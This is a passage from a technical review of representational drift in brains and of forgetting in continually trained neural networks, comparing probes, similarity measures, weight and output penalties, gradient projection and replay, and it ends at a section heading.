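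Researchers who think drift has a purpose argue that a code that never changed would be hard to update. Mau and colleagues think that drift helps the brain add new information to old memories. Aitken and colleagues suggest that dropout-like noise may prevent overfitting in the brain, as it does in artificial networks. Overfitting means learning the quirks of particular examples instead of what they have in common. According to *Stability through plasticity*, drift itself makes memories more robust.

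Some of these benefits come from the process that causes drift rather than from drift itself. Engineers usually switch dropout off after training and freeze the weights, and the network keeps the benefit without drifting further. A brain that goes on learning can't do this, so drift may be a side effect of useful noise. Similarly, a code may become more robust while it is getting sparser, but drifting among equally sparse solutions afterwards brings no further benefit.

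Marking time is a more plausible function of drift itself, because the brain can tell two visits to the same place apart only if something about the code has changed between them. Changes in neurons' excitability could produce that difference. *Drift of neural ensembles driven by slow fluctuations of intrinsic excitability* describes how highly excitable neurons are more likely to join the group that stores a memory. If excitability changes slowly, memories of events close together in time should share more neurons than memories of events far apart.

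GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2026), in *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, reduced drift without changing what the animals experienced. They inhibited granule cells in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus upstream of CA1, while mice revisited familiar virtual environments. Drift in CA1 fell markedly, so noise within CA1 can't be its only cause. The drift was also concentrated around the transitions between episodes instead of building up steadily, which would suit a code that separates one episode from the next.

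This makes drift look regulated, but drift could be regulated without being useful in itself. To show that it has a function, researchers would need to find something that mice do worse when drift is reduced, such as remembering which of two visits came first. Even that result would be hard to interpret, because neuroscientists think granule cells help animals tell similar experiences apart, so inhibiting them might impair memory directly.

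## Where forgetting occurs in networks trained on one task after another

A mouse that runs the same maze every day has regular chances to adjust its brain's readout as the code drifts, but an artificial network in a typical experiment on sequential learning does not. Researchers train the network on one set of images and then on another, usually with a separate output layer, or head, for each task on top of shared layers. While the network learns the second task, the first task's head receives no error signal, so its weights stay fixed as the shared layers change. If accuracy on the first task then collapses, the cause may be representation forgetting or only a mismatch between the head and the changed layers.

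Linear probes can separate forgetting at the output from forgetting in the representation. Researchers fit one probe on the first task's training images after the network learns that task, and another on the same images after it learns the second task, then test both on test images. The drop in accuracy from the first probe to the second is representation forgetting, and the drop in the original head's accuracy is forgetting at the output. Davari, Asadi and colleagues introduced this measure in 2022 in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*.

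### The layers that change most

In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, researchers split the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two tasks of five and trained three kinds of image-recognition network on one task and then the other. They compared each layer's responses before and after training on the second task. Layers near the input hardly changed, while those near the output changed a great deal.

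A layer can change without causing forgetting, so the researchers also tested the effects of resetting and freezing layers. After the second task, they reset the highest shared layers to their weights from the end of the first task and left the lower layers in their new state. This raised accuracy on the first task much more than resetting the same number of lower layers did. The restored upper layers could evidently still use the activity of the altered lower ones. Freezing the lowest layers during the second task had little effect on how well the network learned it. CKA and the freezing test gave similar results when the labels stayed the same but the images in each class changed, for example from dolphins to whales within the class "aquatic mammals".

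Davari and colleagues repeated the two-task experiment with fresh probes at every level of the network. The table gives their results for a ResNet, together with the CKA scores from the earlier work.

| Part of the network | Accuracy after task 1 | Accuracy after task 2 | Change in points | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on block 1 | 63.5% | 64.6% | +1.1 | 0.97 |
| Probe on block 2 | 68.2% | 69.5% | +1.3 | 0.93 |
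| Probe on block 3 | 71.6% | 71.3% | −0.3 | 0.88 |
| Probe on block 4 | 77.6% | 76.5% | −1.1 | 0.78 |
| Probe on block 5 | 80.1% | 79.0% | −1.1 | 0.31 |
| Probe on block 6 | 85.8% | 80.1% | −5.7 | 0.22 |
| Original head | about 85% | 63.6% | about −21 | – |

The original head lost almost four times as much accuracy as a probe on the layer directly below it. CKA again predicted forgetting poorly, since blocks 4 and 5 lost the same amount of accuracy although their CKA scores were 0.78 and 0.31. In a VGG network, the last block had a CKA of 0.66 and lost 6.1 points, more than any block of the ResNet.

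The difference was larger over longer sequences. Davari and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes, and by the end the accuracy of the first task's head had fallen from 82.2% to 20.8%, while a newly trained probe still reached 64.8%. Making the network four times as wide raised the old head's final accuracy only to 21.2%, but raised the probe's to 70.5%. This may explain why the earlier researchers, who measured forgetting at the output, saw almost no effect of width. Davari and colleagues concluded that representations often undergo only minimal forgetting, even when training does nothing to prevent it.

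### Forgetting relative to what the task taught

Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, dispute this conclusion. A new head starts at chance, but a fresh probe can do fairly well on a task before the network has trained on it, because earlier tasks have already taught the network useful features. The representation therefore has less to gain from the task, and less to lose afterwards. They propose dividing the loss by the gain:

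relative forgetting = (accuracy right after the task − accuracy later) / (accuracy right after the task − accuracy just before it).

In the following invented case, a task has five classes, so guessing gives 20%.

| | Before the task | Right after it | After later tasks | Points lost | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original head | 20% | 88% | 25% | 63 | 63/68 = 93% |
| Fresh probe | 68% | 88% | 70% | 18 | 18/20 = 90% |

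The head lost more than three times as much as the representation in absolute terms, but both lost nearly everything they had gained from training on the task.

Hess and colleagues found this pattern in a network that learned 19 tasks of five classes each from MiniImageNet, a collection of photographs. For most tasks, the representation lost at least as large a share of its gain as the output did. The first few tasks were an exception, and the representation lost a much smaller share of its gain on them.

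The measure is unstable when a task adds little, because losing one point out of a gain of two counts as 50% forgetting. Hess and colleagues' other test avoids this problem by comparing the network with a second one trained on the same sequence minus one task. Right after the sixth task, a probe for that task was 13.2 points more accurate on the network that had trained on it. By the end of the sequence, this advantage had shrunk to 1.0 point (standard error 1.0). For the first task, it shrank from 23.4 points to 0.1.

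So even the first task, which had seemed well preserved, had left almost nothing specific to it in the network. The network could still represent that task's images well, but so could a network that had never trained on them, because later tasks had taught both the same general features. Across the nine tasks that Hess and colleagues tested, having trained on a task gave an average advantage of about one point. The advantage was slightly positive every time, so a faint trace may survive, but the uncertainty was too large for them to tell.

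This changes how to read Davari and colleagues' results, many of which concern the first task. The probe accuracy of 64.8% after ten tasks shows that the representation was still useful for the first task, but not how much of that usefulness came from training on it. In their two-task result, the losses in the old head and the representation also look closer when measured as shares of what training had added. The old head lost about 21 of the 65 points it had gained over guessing, or 33%. If a probe on the untrained network had scored 60% (an assumed figure), the representation would have lost 5.7 of the roughly 26 points it had gained through training, or 22%.

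Absolute accuracy is the better measure for someone who wants to restore an old skill by fitting a new head. To find out whether a sequential learner has kept what it learned from a particular task, one must compare it with a network that never learned that task.

Forgetting also affects performance on tasks the network has not yet trained on. Hess and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every task and fitted one probe to the combined representations of all the copies. This ensemble learned exactly as the ordinary network did but could not forget. They then tested both on a twentieth task that neither had trained on. Training after the first task improved probe accuracy by 27.4% for the ensemble and 9.3% for the ordinary network. The ensemble's representation had many more dimensions, but the ensemble kept its advantage when the researchers reduced their number. Forgetting in the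 representation therefore slows the accumulation of general knowledge, which contradicts the claim by Zhang and colleagues (2022) that the two are largely separate.

### Representation discrepancy

A probe's accuracy is hard to analyse mathematically, because it depends on a classifier that one must first fit. Kim, Kim and Sohn (2025), in *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning*, replace it with a distance between two snapshots of a network. Let h(x) be a layer's response to an input from an old task just after the network learned that task, and h′(x) its response after further tasks. The representation discrepancy is

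D = min_T max_x ‖h(x) − T h′(x)‖,

where T can be any linear map and x any training input of the old task. One looks for the linear map that best converts the new code back into the old one, and D is the largest error that remains.

If D is zero, any linear classifier C that worked on the old code has an exact equivalent, CT, on the new one. A small D therefore means that a linear probe can do nearly as well as before. A large D is harder to interpret, because the lost part of the code may have been irrelevant to the task. In the earlier example of a map with east, west, north and south, stretching the first unit's activity gives D = 0, and silencing the second unit gives D = 1. CKA was 0.71 in both cases, so D distinguishes two changes that CKA does not.

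Kim and colleagues' main theorem limits the discrepancy in one layer according to how far the code in the layer below has moved. Let ω be the largest movement in the layer below, divided by the length of that layer's longest activity vector. Then

D ≤ μcS (ω² + ω)/(ω² + 1),

where S is the length of the longest activity vector in the layer itself, and μ and c are constants that depend on the network at the end of the old task. The fraction is zero when nothing has moved. It rises to a peak of about 1.21 at ω = 2.4 and then slowly approaches 1. (The paper gives the peak as 1.35, which doesn't follow from its formula.) Kim and colleagues call the rise the forgetting phase and the rest the saturation phase.

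The proof assumes that a linear map can turn each layer's new weights back into its old ones, which was approximately true in the experiments. Deriving the two phases also requires assuming that the code moves in proportion to the number of later tasks. Earlier work had proved that it moves no faster than this, but not that it keeps moving.

The theorem is informative only while the layer below has moved a short way, so it adds little about the saturation phase. A map T that sends every activity vector to zero leaves an error of at most S, so D cannot exceed S in any network. Since μ and c are both at least 1, the theorem's limit for large ω is also at least S.

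A second theorem sets an upper limit on how quickly a layer can reach saturation. The limit is higher for layers nearer the output and lower for wider networks. Kim and colleagues tested these predictions on nine-block ResNets that learned 50 small tasks from CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. A probe for the first task lost accuracy over roughly the next ten tasks and then levelled off. On CIFAR-100, blocks near the output lost more accuracy and levelled off sooner, and wider networks took longer to level off.

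The experiments support the predictions about layers and width better than the theorems do, because the theorems set only an upper limit and the true value could be below it. But the experiments followed the first task, and later training can replace what the network has lost from it. The probe results may have levelled off because the network kept learning the same general features from later tasks, as Hess and colleagues' comparison suggests.

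Upper layers can forget more than lower ones without deeper networks forgetting more overall. In Davari and colleagues' ten-task experiment, probe accuracy on the first task ended at 67.9% in a 101-layer ResNet and 64.8% in an 18-layer one.

### Lost capacity and misaligned readouts

Representation discrepancy treats a layer's code as a whole. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, instead follow its individual features, meaning patterns in the input such as the colour yellow or a curved edge. They assume that each feature i has a direction φᵢ in the layer's activity, so that

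h(x) = Σ fᵢ(x) φᵢ,

where fᵢ(x) measures how strongly the feature is present. Further training can turn φᵢ or change its length. Either change can disrupt the readout, because the later layers still expect the old vector. The feature may also become harder for any readout to separate from the others, which Masip and colleagues describe as a loss of allocated capacity:

Cᵢ = (φᵢ·φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ·φⱼ)².

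For example, a layer of two units might represent yellow as (1, 0) and roundness as (0, 1). Both features have a capacity of 1. If roundness turns and lengthens to (1, 1), the two features overlap, and yellow's capacity falls to 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. If yellow then fades to (0.5, 0), its capacity falls to 0.2. But if yellow had faded without overlap, its capacity would have stayed at 1.

A linear readout can perfectly recover a feature whose capacity is below 1, although Masip and colleagues write that this requires a capacity of 1. With yellow at (1, 0) and roundness at (1, 1), the readout (1, −1) gives 1 for yellow and 0 for roundness. Compared with the original readout (1, 0), it doubles the variance from random noise in the two units. After yellow fades to (0.5, 0), the readout has to become (2, −2), and the noise variance is eight times the original. Low capacity makes information fragile,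 and some interference may be unavoidable when a layer represents more features than it has units.

To see when training causes such damage, Masip and colleagues analysed a model that receives the features directly and predicts ŷ = w·h(x), where w is the readout. Training on a new task by gradient descent on the squared error changes each feature's vector by, on average,

Δφᵢ = −η E[(ŷ − y) fᵢ] w,

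where η is the learning rate and y is the correct answer. A feature that never appears in the new task has fᵢ = 0 throughout, so its vector stays exactly where it was. This is the best case, although weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, can still make the feature fade.

Forgetting is worst when the new task uses the same features as the old one but gives them conflicting meanings. For example, yellow might be evidence for an answer in one task and against it in the next. Features that are present but irrelevant in the new task can also be lost, because training on that task doesn't reward the network for keeping them distinct.

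More readouts make this worse. A feature has no effect on a readout if it lies in that readout's null space. With ten units, one readout leaves a nine-dimensional null space, but five independent readouts share a null space of only five dimensions.

The model behaved as expected in simulations with five successive tasks. Forgetting was worst when all features were active in every task but each task depended on different ones. In that case, the features faded and overlapped more, and adding readouts increased the damage. Adding linear layers below the features made the losses much worse. With these layers, some forgetting occurred even when the tasks shared no features, apparently because the feature vectors had grown and no longer matched the old readouts.

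These cases help explain why tasks of intermediate similarity can interfere most. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* contains a simpler model of this effect, in which the features are frozen and only a shared head learns. One step of training on new examples x′ changes the output for an old input x by

Δf(x) = −η Σ (h(x)·h(x′)) ∂L/∂f(x′),

where L is the error on the new task. If the new images evoke activity at right angles to the old, the dot products are zero and nothing changes. If the two tasks are identical, the changes are large but help with both. The old task suffers when the representations overlap but the correct answers differ. The researchers confirmed this by blending old and new training examples in different proportions, and found the most forgetting at intermediate mixtures. In this model, all forgetting occurs in the readout, since the representation never changes.

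Masip and colleagues also looked for the two kinds of damage in a vision transformer that learned CIFAR-10 as five tasks of two classes each. Because no one knows a real network's features in advance, they used a crosscoder to estimate them. A crosscoder is an auxiliary network that finds a common set of features across several snapshots of the network and gives each feature a separate vector in each snapshot. For the five most important features of each task, overlap stayed fairly stable, but the vectors mostly became shorter as the network learned later tasks.

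Masip and colleagues then built new heads from the features' current vectors, weighted by each feature's original importance. This restored the old accuracy only for the first task, which shared features with the second. The other tasks improved only slightly. The new heads should have restored accuracy on all of them if misaligned readouts were the whole problem, so Masip and colleagues concluded that fading was the main cause.

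This is weaker evidence of lost information than a failed probe would be. Masip and colleagues constructed the new heads with a formula instead of fitting them to the old task's images, and a fitted probe can compensate for a faint feature by giving it a larger weight. The crosscoder's features are also estimates, and the researchers call the results preliminary. In two earlier layers, the features gained capacity, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that lower layers stay unchanged.

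### What a fresh probe can and cannot show

A fresh probe learns from a full set of labelled examples of the old task, so its success shows that the skill can be recovered with those examples. With fewer examples, recovery may be only partial. Davari and colleagues kept five images per class and assigned each new image to the class whose average representation was closest. This method reached 48.0% accuracy on the first of ten tasks in a network trained with a contrastive loss, which draws the representations of same-class images together.

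Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, show that a network can fail to use information it retains about old tasks, even while it still trains on some old examples. They trained networks on sequences of tasks from three image collections and mixed in stored images from earlier tasks (replay). With a small store, a fresh probe could still separate the old classes, but the network's own head misclassified many of their images. This gap between probe and head disappeared only when the network replayed nearly all the old data. It was largest when all tasks shared one head, and much smaller when each task had its own.

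Their explanation is that the stored images of a class end up in a tight cluster, while other images of the same class remain spread out. In a simplified case, the stored images of two classes might lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), while the full classes extend far above and below those points. A vertical boundary between them classifies every image correctly. A slanted boundary through (0, 0) can separate the stored images just as well but put an unseen image at (1, 3) in the wrong class. Training the head on the stored images does not favour the vertical boundary, but a probe fitted to the full classes finds it.

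Lanzillotta and colleagues also explain how information about old classes can survive without replay. Once a network has fitted its current data, training changes the old classes' features only in the directions that distinguish the current classes. The information that still separates the old classes lies in other directions, which the head no longer uses and only weight decay shrinks. With their CIFAR-100 settings (a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0001), the average activity in those directions would take about 69,000 training steps to halve. The theory describes the end of training on each task and leaves out the first steps after a switch, when much of the forgetting may begin.

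Testing whether a network uses the information requires an intervention, such as restoring some of its old layers and checking whether its behaviour returns. If it does, this shows only that the old layers can use the information; the current network may not. A probe also tests only the distinctions in its labels. If a network can still separate cats from dogs but has lost all information about their breeds, a probe for cats and dogs will not detect the loss.

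## Training methods that hold weights, representations or outputs fixed

Researchers have developed many ways to stop a network from forgetting one task while it trains on the next. Most of them add a term to the training objective:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + λP(θ).

L_new is the error on the new task, P rises as the network moves away from what it learned before, and λ sets how much P counts relative to L_new. Nothing protects the old task when λ is zero, and the network can hardly learn the new one when λ is very large.

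The methods differ in what P measures, and so in whether they keep weights, representations or outputs steady. This makes them useful as experiments on the three kinds of stability. Gradient projection is the exception in the table because it restricts training steps without changing the objective.

| Method | What it keeps steady | What the learner must keep from old tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic weight consolidation | Weights that mattered for old tasks | The old weights and an importance value for each |
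| Gradient projection | Outputs for old inputs, as long as steps are small | The directions of weight change that affect old tasks |
| Representation anchoring | The activity that chosen inputs evoke | Those inputs and the old activity |
| Learning without Forgetting | Old readouts' outputs for the new task's inputs | A copy of the old network |
| Functional regularization with stored inputs | Outputs for the stored inputs | Those inputs and the old outputs |
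| Replay | Performance on stored examples | Those examples with their correct answers |

### Penalties on changing weights

The best-known form of parameter regularization is elastic weight consolidation, or EWC:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fₖ(θₖ − θₖ*)².

Here θₖ* is the value of weight k at the end of the old task, and Fₖ is the weight's importance for that task, which EWC takes from the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. Moving a weight by 0.5 adds 1 to the sum if its importance is 4, but only 0.0025 if its importance is 0.01.

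Kao, Jensen and colleagues (2021), in *Natural continual learning*, explain where this formula comes from. Suppose a learner knew how plausible every possible setting of the weights was, given the data D₁ from the old task. By Bayes' rule, it could then learn from the new data D₂ and reach the same result as if it had both data sets:

p(θ|D₁, D₂) ∝ p(θ|D₁) p(D₂|θ).

The learner would no longer need the old data. But no one can calculate p(θ|D₁) exactly for a large network, so EWC replaces it with a bell curve centred on the old weights, narrow for important weights and wide for unimportant ones. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that curve. In theory λ, the strength of the penalty, should then be 1, but Kao and colleagues note that researchers have had to change it by several orders of magnitude to get good results.

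EWC's approximation treats each weight separately, so it can misjudge the effect of changing several weights together. Suppose that an old task's output is w₁ + w₂ and that every entry of the full Fisher matrix is 1. Raising w₁ by 1 and lowering w₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged, and the penalty under the full matrix is 0. Raising both weights by 1 changes the output by 2, and the penalty is 2. EWC keeps only the diagonal, so its penalty is 1 in both cases, which is too high for the harmless change and too low for the harmful one.

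Better importance estimates can reduce this problem. Kao and colleagues use an approximation that keeps some of the interactions between weights. Synaptic intelligence (SI) needs less computation and adds up how much each weight contributed to reducing the error during training. However, van de Ven and colleagues consider it inherently very hard to estimate a weight's importance correctly, because a deep network's behaviour depends on its weights in a complicated way.

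Even with an exact penalty, a network can forget an earlier task, because the penalty changes where the minima of the loss are but does not ensure that training reaches the right one or avoids damage on the way. Kao and colleagues showed this with a two-weight toy problem where they could use the exact penalty. Ordinary gradient descent eventually found weights that suited both tasks, but it first passed through a region where error on the first task was high. When the second task had a more uneven loss surface, training could also stop at a minimum where the network had permanently forgotten the first task.

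### Steps that avoid disturbing old tasks

Gradient projection removes the part of a training step that would change the network's output on old inputs. Suppose a network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and an old task contains only the input (1, 1). The output for that input stays the same if one weight increases by as much as the other decreases. If the new task calls for a step of (3, 1), the method removes the part that lies along (1, 1), which is (2, 2), and takes the remaining step of (1, −1). This step lies in the null space for the old input, so the old output does not change.

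If the new task calls for a step of (1, 1), the projection removes the whole step and the network learns nothing. Old tasks can use up the available directions. If a layer has 100 inputs and each task's inputs occupy ten new dimensions, ten tasks leave no direction free. Kao and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose the protected directions, and how such methods behave as the tasks begin to fill the network's capacity.

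Gradient episodic memory (GEM), a looser variant, stores some examples from old tasks and uses them to find and remove only the part of a step that would raise the error on those tasks. Unlike strict orthogonal projection, it allows steps that would reduce that error.

Some projection methods merely slow down movement in the important directions. In that case, as Kao and colleagues point out, a network that trains for long enough will still reach the best weights for the new task, wherever they are, and may forget the old one. Their own method therefore combines projection with a weight penalty:

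θ ← θ + γ[Λ⁻¹∇ℓ(θ) − (θ − μ)].

In this rule, γ is the learning rate, ℓ measures how well the network fits the new data, μ is the old set of weights, and Λ is a matrix of their importance for old tasks. If two weights have importances of 100 and 1, and the new task's gradient is the same for both, the first moves a hundredth as far as the second. The term −(θ − μ) moves both back towards their old values, which keeps them from drifting indefinitely. Kao and colleagues report that this method outperformed both weight penalties and projection alone, in feedforward and recurrent networks.

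### Penalties on changing outputs

Weights matter to a user only through the outputs they produce, so a penalty on weight changes makes sense if distance between weights tracks distance between functions. Benjamin and colleagues tested this on image classifiers when most protective methods worked on weights. They trained three networks from different random starting points. The weights began far apart and moved further apart, but their functions were nearly the same at first and followed almost the same path early in training.

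Within a single network, the same amount of weight change altered the outputs more early in training than late in training. For most of training, epochs (full passes through the training data) in which the weights moved further tended to change the outputs less. The outputs also kept changing after the test error had levelled off at around epoch 60.

Benjamin and colleagues therefore proposed a penalty on the change in the function itself:

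L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2)‖f_θ − f_old‖.

A few hundred examples were enough to estimate this distance to within a few per cent. To test the penalty, they trained a network on eight versions of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled differently in each version. They stored 1,024 old examples along with the network's earlier outputs for them. The output penalty preserved accuracy on the first version better than EWC or retraining on the same 1,024 examples did, but SI did better still. Evidently, a weight penalty can outperform an output penalty even when weights correspond poorly to functions.

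Learning without Forgetting, or LwF, avoids storing old examples. Before training on a new task, it passes the new task's inputs through the old network and records the outputs for the old tasks. It then penalises changes in those outputs, typically with

P = κ² KL( softmax(z_old/κ) ‖ softmax(z_new/κ) ),

where z stands for the scores that go into the softmax. The "temperature" κ makes the probabilities less extreme. For example, scores of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 88% and 12%, but at a temperature of 2 they give 73% and 27%. Unlikely answers, which an ordinary KL divergence mostly ignores, then count for more.

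The weakness of LwF is its choice of inputs. van de Ven and colleagues write that it tends to work well when the tasks' inputs have a similar structure, such as when all are natural photographs, but that it isn't guaranteed to work well in general. If a language model's new task were solving algebra problems, for example, keeping its outputs on those problems steady would put little direct constraint on how it answers a dangerous request. Even random patterns can serve as inputs for simple problems, as Robins showed in 1995, but harder problems need inputs that represent the old tasks.

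The stored inputs can also be poorly chosen. In the small linear network, one weight change left the output for (1, 0) unchanged but reversed the output for (0, 1). An output penalty with (1, 0) as its only stored input would be zero for that change, so it would not prevent it.

### Choosing which outputs to protect

Pan, Swaroop and colleagues (2020) noted in *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* that output penalties had not consistently beaten weight penalties, and suspected that this was partly because of how the stored examples were chosen. For a task with two classes, their method stores the examples with the highest value of p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one class. This value is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. The stored examples therefore tend to lie close to the boundary between the classes, where a small change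 in the network could change the predicted class.

Their penalty also takes account of how certain the network was about each old prediction, and of how the predictions depend on each other:

P = ½ Σ (m − m_old)ᵀ K⁻¹ (m − m_old).

The sum runs over the old tasks, m lists the network's predictions for a task's stored examples, and K contains the estimated variances and covariances of those predictions. If two predictions are independent and have variances of 0.01 and 0.1, changing the first adds ten times as much to the sum as changing the second by the same amount.

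Pan and colleagues tested each part of the method on ten tasks made of scrambled digits. A plain output penalty on randomly chosen examples gave an average accuracy of 87.9%. Either choosing the examples carefully or adding K to the penalty raised this to 94.6%, and doing both gave 94.9%. They list two weight-based methods, EWC and SI, at 84% and 86%, but a more elaborate one reached 93%, or 94.6% with some stored data. The best output-based and weight-based methods therefore differed very little.

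The choice of weight penalty could matter even more. When Pan and colleagues split the digits into five tasks of two digits each, the weight penalties SI and EWC scored 98.9% and 63.1%, while their own method scored 99.0%. Their method had a clearer lead over the weight penalties on photographs from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. There, the choice of stored examples became critical when memory was small. With ten examples, careful selection gave an average accuracy of 70% and random selection gave 45%.

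On the photographs, the output penalty's advantage over EWC came from learning new tasks better. Experience with earlier tasks raised accuracy on new ones by 6.1 points with the output penalty but only 0.2 with EWC, compared with a network trained on each new task alone. Both methods caused similarly little forgetting. After training on all the tasks, accuracy on earlier ones had fallen by an average of 2.6 points with the output penalty and 2.3 with EWC.

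Later work makes any general ranking of these methods doubtful. Iordache, Burceanu and Dascalu (2026), in *Same Methods, Different Rankings*, compared five methods, including EWC, SI, LwF and GEM, on five image collections. They varied how many of a ResNet-18's eight blocks were trainable, from only the last to all eight, and tested eleven task orders per collection. They measured how well the rankings of the methods agreed using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The average was 0.79 on one collection and as low as 0.49 on another, which means that about a quarter of all pairs of methods were ranked in the opposite order.

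Some of these reversals may come from the experimental settings. Iordache and colleagues used the same penalty strengths throughout, although a strength that suits one block may not suit eight blocks. The blocks that could not learn also kept their random starting weights, unlike the frozen layers of a pretrained network. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat the older comparisons as evidence that protecting outputs always works better than protecting weights.

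### Replay

Replay mixes old examples into the new training, so the network minimises

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + L_replay(θ),

where L_replay is the error on the old examples. This differs from an output penalty in a way that is easy to miss. If the old network gave a photograph of a cat a 60% chance of showing a cat, an output penalty tries to keep the figure at 60%, but replay with the correct label pushes it towards 100%. Replay therefore doesn't hold the weights, the representation or even the outputs fixed. It holds the network to the right answers on the examples it replays.

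The two methods overlap in practice. In generative replay, a second network produces imitations of old inputs, and an earlier version of the main network usually labels them. van de Ven and colleagues therefore count most generative replay as functional regularization. Generative replay also depends on the quality of the imitations, and a good generator is hard to train when the data are complex or arrive bit by bit.

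Storing real examples avoids this problem, but it takes up memory and may be impossible if the data are private. Retraining on them also takes computing time, though this time need not grow as fast as the number of tasks, because preventing forgetting usually takes less training than learning a task in the first place. Van de Ven and colleagues also mention a proposal from cognitive science to replay only old items that resemble the new ones, since unrelated items should interfere little with each other.

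Lanzillotta and colleagues found that a network with too few stored examples can learn those examples and still misclassify other images of the same class. Benjamin and colleagues suspected the same problem when retraining on 1,024 old digits did worse than penalising changes in the network's outputs for those digits.

Replay also helps a network distinguish between classes from different tasks. Suppose it learns to tell cats from dogs and later horses from deer. If the task is known for each image, the network only has to choose between two animals. Otherwise it must also tell cats from horses, which it can't learn from either task alone. Replay lets it train on cats and horses together. Keeping the old weights fixed can't provide this comparison, and weight penalties often work poorly here.

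### What happens to the code under each method

Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, directly compared how these methods affect the representation. They trained a ResNet-18 on 20 tasks, each with five classes from the photograph collection ImageNet. After every task, they showed the network the same held-out images from the first task and compared its activity with that at earlier stages. They trained ten networks from different starting points in each of four conditions: ordinary training, EWC, LwF and replay with 300 stored images per class. They avoided a common type of normalisation that keeps running averages over the training data, because changes in those averages between tasks could have looked like drift.

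With ordinary training, the network learned each new task and soon lost the earlier ones. With replay, it retained the most while continuing to learn, but its representations still changed. At every measured stage of the network, the similarity between old and new activity fell steadily as the number of intervening tasks grew. This counts as representational drift because performance on the first task stayed high. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) preserved old tasks better than ordinary training, and the network's representations changed at an intermediate rate.

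EWC almost froze the code, but the network then learned later tasks poorly. Si and Qin set λ, the penalty strength, to 500,000. Benjamin and colleagues used 500 and Iordache and colleagues 5,000, although these figures aren't strictly comparable because the scale depends on the network and the data. At 500,000, even a weight with an importance of 0.00001 has an effective penalty of 5, so weights that hardly matter to the old tasks are also held in place. Si and Qin therefore treat EWC as an example of what happens when the code is nearly frozen, not as a fair competitor.

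The drift under replay left much of the geometry intact. In the last three of the network's four stages, the CKA between neighbouring snapshots was 0.87 to 0.97, and after 19 further tasks it was still about 0.68 to 0.80. The activity vectors for individual images changed much more. Images of the same class stayed in recognisable clusters, although the clusters moved. The first stage was an exception, with a CKA of only about 0.64 even between neighbouring snapshots, which doesn't fit well with the 0.97 found for the first block in the earlier two-task experiment.

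Si and Qin found a similar pattern in a recurrent network, whose activity unfolds over time. The network had 256 hidden units and learned 18 short tasks like those neuroscientists give animals, such as responding to a stimulus after a delay or deciding which of two stimuli is stronger. Without protection, performance on most earlier tasks fell to near chance. With replay of 300 trials per old task, accuracy was almost always at least 0.95. The few exceptions included "Go" tasks, which require a response towards a stimulus, just after the network had learned "Anti" tasks, which require the opposite response. Conflicts of this kind caused the most forgetting in Masip and colleagues' model.

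To measure drift in this network, Si and Qin joined the activity of all units at all moments of a trial into one long vector. The correlation between these vectors fell to 0.59 for the most distant snapshots. It was about 0.63 for each unit's average activity over a trial, and about 0.43 for the time course of individual units. The different phases of a trial could still be distinguished. As in the T-maze, this is evidence of stable performance with a changing code, but an accuracy of 0.95 doesn't show that the outputs themselves stayed the same.

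The comparison between methods is less conclusive than the drift itself. Si and Qin did not match the methods on retention, learning of new tasks or weight change, so EWC might have frozen the code because its penalty was too strong. Neither EWC nor LwF worked reliably enough in the recurrent network to allow a comparison there. All the networks learned the tasks in the same order and were told which task each test came from, so they never had to distinguish between classes from different tasks.

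### The cost of holding a representation still

Si and Qin also tested the effect of representational stability within a single method. They kept replay in place and added a penalty for moving the first task's code. The network stored the activity that a fixed set of images had evoked after the first task, and the penalty was

P = average of ‖h′(x) − h(x)‖² / average of ‖h(x)‖².

The averages cover the images and the last two stages of the network. If an image produced the vector (3, 1) after the first task and now produces (3, 2), the squared change is 1 and the squared length of the old vector is 10, so the penalty is 0.1.

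Strengthening this anchor reduced drift in the code and left accuracy on the first task about the same. But the network learned new tasks less well, and its accuracy on them was lower at the strengths where the code drifted less. Replay already protected the first task, so anchoring its representation did not visibly improve retention.

This doesn't prove that drift helps learning. Any extra penalty restricts training, and this one may have blocked useful changes for reasons largely unrelated to drift. Drift could be a harmless by-product of the weight changes that new tasks require. Si and Qin also leave open whether another kind of anchor could reduce drift with less harm to learning.

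*Keep Moving* (Anthes, Thorat and colleagues, 2023) separates any change in the last hidden layer into a part that alters the old readout's output and a part in the readout's null space, which doesn't. Only the first part can cause forgetting. A readout for ten classes responds to at most ten independent directions, so in a layer with many more units than that, most directions of change are harmless to the old task.

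Anthes and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and then on ten tasks from CIFAR-100. They varied the strength of each protective method and compared the methods at settings that gave roughly equal accuracy on the first task, which avoids one of the main problems with Si and Qin's comparison. At equal retention, the methods that allowed more change in the null space also learned the last task better. Replay and GEM did well, while EWC, SI and LwF learned less at settings that gave high retention. The weight penalties in EWC and SI restricted harmless changes as well as harmful ones.

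The researchers averaged only three repetitions. Comparing whole methods also can't isolate the cause, so they studied a linear model in which they could restrict each part of the change separately. Change in directions that affect the old readout reduced retention, while restricting change in its null space reduced only the ability to learn. For deeper layers, they had to estimate the harmless directions from gradients, because a change there passes through several nonlinear steps before reaching the readout.

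Si and Qin's anchor restricted changes in every direction. The network's last stage had 512 channels, while a readout for five classes is sensitive to at most five directions in the layer it reads. Anchoring only those directions might protect the old task and interfere much less with new learning, but the anchor would then resemble an output penalty, and the rest of the code could drift.

### Which methods allow drift

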